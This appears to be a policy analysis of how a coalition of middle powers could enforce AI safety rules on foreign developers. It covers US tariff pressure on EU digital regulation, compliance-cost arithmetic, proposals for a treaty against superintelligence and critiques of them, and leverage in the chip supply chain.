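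China's Ministry of Commerce issued its own rules in January 2021. A Chinese company must tell the ministry within 30 days if a foreign law stops it from doing normal business with a third country. The ministry can then forbid companies to obey that law, and if someone obeys it anyway, a company harmed as a result can sue. These rules target measures such as American sanctions that stop Chinese companies from trading with Iran. They may not cover conditions that a treaty member sets on sales in its own market. China's Data Security Law, also from 2021, may be a greater obstacle. It forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without permission, so a Chinese developer might be free to make its model safer but unable to show a foreign regulator that it had.

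### What a penalty at home does to the developer's decision

A developer gains from complying if its profit in member markets (*P*) exceeds the direct cost of compliance (*C*) plus the cheaper of two further costs: losing profit elsewhere by selling one version (*L*), or keeping two versions (*D*). Let *H* be the yearly cost of any punishment from the home government, counted separately from *L*. The developer now gains from complying if

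*P* > *C* + min(*L*, *D*) + *H*

In the invented example, a developer with $10 billion in revenue paid $500 million a year to comply. The home government could drive it out of member markets with these penalties:

| Share of revenue from member markets | Gain from complying before any penalty | Yearly penalty that would make it leave |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None; it would lose $300 million | None needed |
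| 15% | $100 million | More than $100 million |
| 30% | $700 million | More than $700 million |

The penalty need not be a fine. Losing government contracts or an export licence could easily cost a frontier developer more than $700 million.

A home government might object only to changes that affect its own citizens. In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, warned more than a dozen American technology companies about complying with European and British rules. If they censored Americans or weakened their privacy to satisfy a foreign government, Ferguson wrote, they might be breaking American consumer law. A company can avoid that kind of penalty by making a separate version for foreign customers, so the condition becomes

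*P* > *C* + min(*L* + *H*, *D*)

Suppose members require the developer to screen its training data. With no penalty, it would sell the screened model everywhere, because that costs $200 million in lost profit and a second version costs $800 million. If the home government adds a $1 billion penalty for changing the domestic product, selling two versions becomes cheaper. The total cost of compliance rises from $500 million to $1.1 billion. A developer with 30 percent of its revenue in member markets would still comply there, but customers elsewhere would get the unscreened model. The home government would have stopped the Brussels effect without driving its company out of member markets.

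If treaty members require a developer to hand over test results and its home government forbids this, the developer can obey both only by leaving member markets. A strict blocking law can rule out leaving too, if the home government treats it as a way of obeying the foreign rule. European companies faced this problem in Iran, where American sanctions penalised them for staying and the EU's blocking statute forbade them to leave in order to comply with the sanctions. Treaty members could avoid some of these conflicts by accepting equivalent tests by the developer's home regulator.

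### Tariffs, chips and models

A home government can also put pressure on the treaty's members rather than on its own companies. The main American tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. It lets the US Trade Representative (USTR), the president's chief trade negotiator, investigate foreign practices that seem unfair and respond with tariffs or with fees and restrictions on services.

The home government can respond with tariffs that cost treaty members far more than the AI trade covered by the rule is worth. The EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. An extra 10 percent tariff on those goods would come to €53 billion a year if trade stayed the same. American importers would pay it at the border, but European exporters would lose sales or have to cut their prices.

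Some members would be more exposed to retaliation than others. The United States buys about a fifth of the goods the EU exports, but about three-quarters of Canada's. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its 3 percent tax on digital services. Canada dropped the tax two days later, the day before the first payments were due.

Governments can also cut off supplies. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company that makes simple chips for cars. China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, European carmakers warned of shortages, and the Dutch suspended their order in November.

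The US government has already shown that it can cut off foreign access to American AI models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes an export-control directive in June 2026 that required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. The government could use the same power to retaliate against treaty members, although this directive was not a reprisal. Withholding a model that members had already banned would not threaten them, so the government would have to withhold the approved models their hospitals and companies relied on. American developers would then lose those sales too.

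### American pressure on the EU's digital rules

The Trump administration has threatened the EU over its digital rules since February 2025. That month the president told agencies to examine foreign rules that he said discriminated against American technology companies, according to The Next Web's *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*. His memorandum named the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and the Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content on large platforms. In April the European Commission still imposed its first fines under the DMA, €500 million on Apple and €200 million on Meta.

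In July 2025 the two sides reached a trade deal that capped American tariffs on most EU goods at 15 percent. The Commission refused to make concessions on the two digital laws or the AI Act, Euronews (2025) reported. Further threats and offers followed:

- **August 2025:** Trump threatened countries that taxed or regulated American technology companies with tariffs and limits on chip exports.
- **November 2025:** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick offered to lower the 50 percent tariff on European steel and aluminium if the EU relaxed its digital rules.
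- **December 2025:** USTR threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies. It named nine, including the French AI developer Mistral, according to TechInformed. A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, among them Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen the Digital Services Act.
- **June 2026:** Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on any country that taxed American companies' digital services, a day after the EU ratified the trade deal, as Stan reported in *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (2026).

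The most serious clash came in July 2026, when the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA. The next day Trump announced a formal investigation of the EU's trade practices and said the EU would "pay a very big price". Twenty-five American lawmakers had asked for such an investigation before the fine (Corlin and Ruffino, 2026, *EU seeks dialogue with US as tensions rise after Google fine*). But in late November, investigations into "digital discrimination" had yet to begin, according to Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026), which summarises a Politico article.

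Washington has meanwhile imposed or proposed tariffs on legal grounds other than the EU's digital rules. In July it announced tariffs on the EU and other trading partners over forced labour. In November USTR (2026) found that 14 economies had unfair excess capacity in manufacturing. It proposed a 15 percent tariff on EU goods and up to 20 percent on Chinese ones, with comments due by 5 January 2027, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026). But Lutnick's offer on steel showed how easily the administration can use one trade dispute to bargain over another.

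The US has also targeted countries outside the EU. In July 2025 USTR opened a case against Brazil that covers digital trade and electronic payments, along with ethanol, deforestation and other complaints (USTR, *Section 301 Investigations*). In April 2026 Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, told Congress that he hoped to see "outcomes" on digital rules from South Korea and Australia as well as the EU (The Korea Times, 2026).

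### How the EU has responded

The EU has publicly refused to bargain. Teresa Ribera, a vice-president of the Commission, said in response to Lutnick that the digital rulebook was "not up for negotiation", according to Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025). By April 2026, though, the two sides were discussing the DMA, "really for the first time ever", according to Greer. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) quotes this remark and sets out how Washington could open a case against the DMA if the talks fail.

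The EU has also avoided retaliating. It accepted the July tariffs because they stayed within the 15 percent cap. It has a strong tool, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since 2023 that grew out of China's trade pressure on Lithuania. If another country uses trade to force a change in European policy, the EU can respond with tariffs, export controls, limits on investment or exclusion from its market. A large majority of member governments must first agree that coercion occurred. French President Emmanuel Macron said in August 2025 that sanctions over the digital rules would amount to coercion and require a response, Agence Europe reported. An analyst quoted in DW's *Digital taxes put US-EU trade talks under pressure* thought that moving from no response to an untried instrument would damage the EU's credibility.

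European governments had become bolder by late 2026. The journalist Mark Scott traces the change to Trump's failed attempt early that year to annex Greenland, a Danish territory, in *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust* (2026). In November EU leaders discussed a levy on digital companies with worldwide turnover above €750 million. Diplomats told Politico that many countries feared a clash less after the Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections. "They aren't letting up, so what do we have to lose?" one said. But Ireland and Malta opposed the levy, and Sweden objects to new EU-wide taxes in principle.

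These disputes mostly concern competition, online content and tax. The Commission has yet to fine an American developer under the AI Act or withdraw its model from the market, so the investigations it was preparing into OpenAI and Anthropic could provoke the first direct confrontation over AI safety. The EU's record suggests that it will keep imposing fines despite American pressure. But excluding a leading model would be a much greater provocation than a fine, and would also hurt European businesses.

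### A coalition without the superpowers

Conjecture, an AI company in London, and the campaign group ControlAI think countries without leading developers could do much more together. They propose a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence. It would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population, even if the United States and China refused to join.

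Members would restrict the AI services they import from non-members and the hardware and software for building AI that they export to them. If a country's AI research crossed agreed limits, all members would respond together, first with tighter export controls and targeted sanctions, then with broad embargoes, and eventually with complete economic isolation. This joint response is meant to be predictable and to spread any retaliation across the coalition.

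Conjecture and ControlAI expect the coalition to attract more members as it grows, because countries that stayed out would lose more. They also hope to use the rivalry between the United States and China. Once the coalition was large enough, either country could hurt the other badly by joining, and the last country outside would face the rest of the world alone. They warn that this has to happen early, because a government that believed it was close to superintelligence might accept enormous losses for a chance of permanent dominance.

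In extreme cases, members could treat dangerous AI research as an imminent threat comparable to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. This claim has little support in international law. The UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments also accept force against an attack that is about to happen, but training a model is not an attack. Members would have to persuade others that the training itself would bring catastrophe, while experts still disagreed about the danger. Attacking a nuclear-armed state could also cause the kind of disaster the treaty was meant to prevent.

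### Leicht's objections

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht praises this plan's honesty about what it would take to constrain the superpowers, but calls it an "outright impossible sell". He has three main objections.

He thinks AI has become too prominent for rules to spread quietly. In his view, the GDPR did spread that way, and officials built up habits of compliance before opponents organised. He also agrees with Ryngaert that a condition on access to a market companies can't afford to leave works much like a direct order, in this case about how they develop AI.

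He also expects Washington to protect its companies. When a European rule becomes burdensome, a developer can ask the administration for help, and Leicht doubts that even a Democratic president would encourage Europeans to regulate American AI. Finally, he thinks members would desert the coalition, because each could gain a lot from a separate deal with the United States. He would rather these countries prepare for AI's effects, for instance by strengthening their defences against criminals who use it.

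The events of 2026 fit Leicht's view of Washington better than his view of public attention. The administration responded to the Google fine within a day. But the Commission had imposed that fine after 17 months of public threats, and the publicity may even have helped, because European leaders could present their rules as a defence of sovereignty. Twenty governments also backed the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI, although the call committed them to little.

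### How much leverage would the coalition have?

The EU has about 18 percent of world output, so adding Britain would take the coalition past the 20 percent target. The population requirement is much harder to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have about 30 percent of the world's output but only 9 percent of its people. The coalition would also need India, which did not sign the September call, or several countries as large as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. Many of these governments care more about getting access to AI than about restricting it.

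Even then, the coalition's markets would be too small to secure the limits it wants on models' abilities. Suppose our developer's sales match each region's share of world output, so that a coalition with 20 percent of output supplies 20 percent of its revenue. The developer would earn $800 million there, and screening its training data would cost $500 million, so it would comply unless its home government threatened a penalty of more than $300 million for doing so. But it would accept a limit on the abilities of every model it trained only if the coalition supplied more than 45 percent of its revenue. All the countries outside the United States and China together have about 57 percent of world output, so the coalition would need members with nearly four-fifths of that. A complete ban on superintelligence could cost the developer far more than such a limit.

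Members also depend on American models. The research group Epoch AI listed 59 American models as notable in 2025, compared with 35 from China and eight from South Korea, according to Korean government figures that Brookings cites. Members that banned American models could use their own, but these also rely on American hardware. Japan's Noetra project, which is building models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Chinese open-weight models are a cheap alternative, but a coalition against superintelligence could hardly welcome them if China had also refused to join.

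The June 2026 directive showed that Washington can withdraw models for its own reasons, so members have less reason to avoid a confrontation in order to keep their access. Brookings recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool their public purchasing to build alternatives for hospitals, power grids and other critical services. Having these alternatives would also make a later ban on unsafe models less disruptive. But building the alternatives would take years and probably cost several hundred billion dollars.

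Leicht's warning about desertion is most convincing for a coalition of separate states. Washington could offer one government lower tariffs and a guaranteed supply of chips in return for leaving, and the retaliation would then fall more heavily on those that stayed. The EU is harder to divide because no member government can exempt itself from the AI Act.

The United States has also begun to organise the countries that such a coalition would need. Japan, South Korea and the EU belong to Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on supply chains for chips and AI. According to Brookings, Reuters reported in August 2026 on a draft State Department letter saying that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" that conflicted with American expectations. The immediate target was an AI organisation that China had founded in July, but the wording could also cover a treaty among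 American allies.

Members' strongest leverage is in the chip industry. Chipmakers depend on ASML for machines that no other company makes, on Japanese companies for many of their materials, and on South Korean companies for most of the specialised memory that AI chips need. A memory embargo would hurt American developers within months. A ban on selling new ASML machines would take longer, because chipmakers could keep using the machines they already had.

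China showed in 2025 that this kind of pressure can work on the United States. After China restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, the United States agreed to lower some tariffs and suspend a new export control. But Japan and South Korea, unlike China, depend on American troops for their defence. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, relies heavily on American military support and would be very unlikely to join an embargo. The United States could also retaliate within the chip industry, for example by withholding the American parts used in ASML's most advanced machines.

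Leicht accepts that these countries have real leverage but thinks using it would be "economically suicidal". Brookings also advises against using chip supplies to apply pressure, though it hopes mutual dependence will encourage restraint. Members' threat of an embargo would probably be more credible if they used it to deter American retaliation against a modest safety rule than if they used it to make the United States give up superintelligence.
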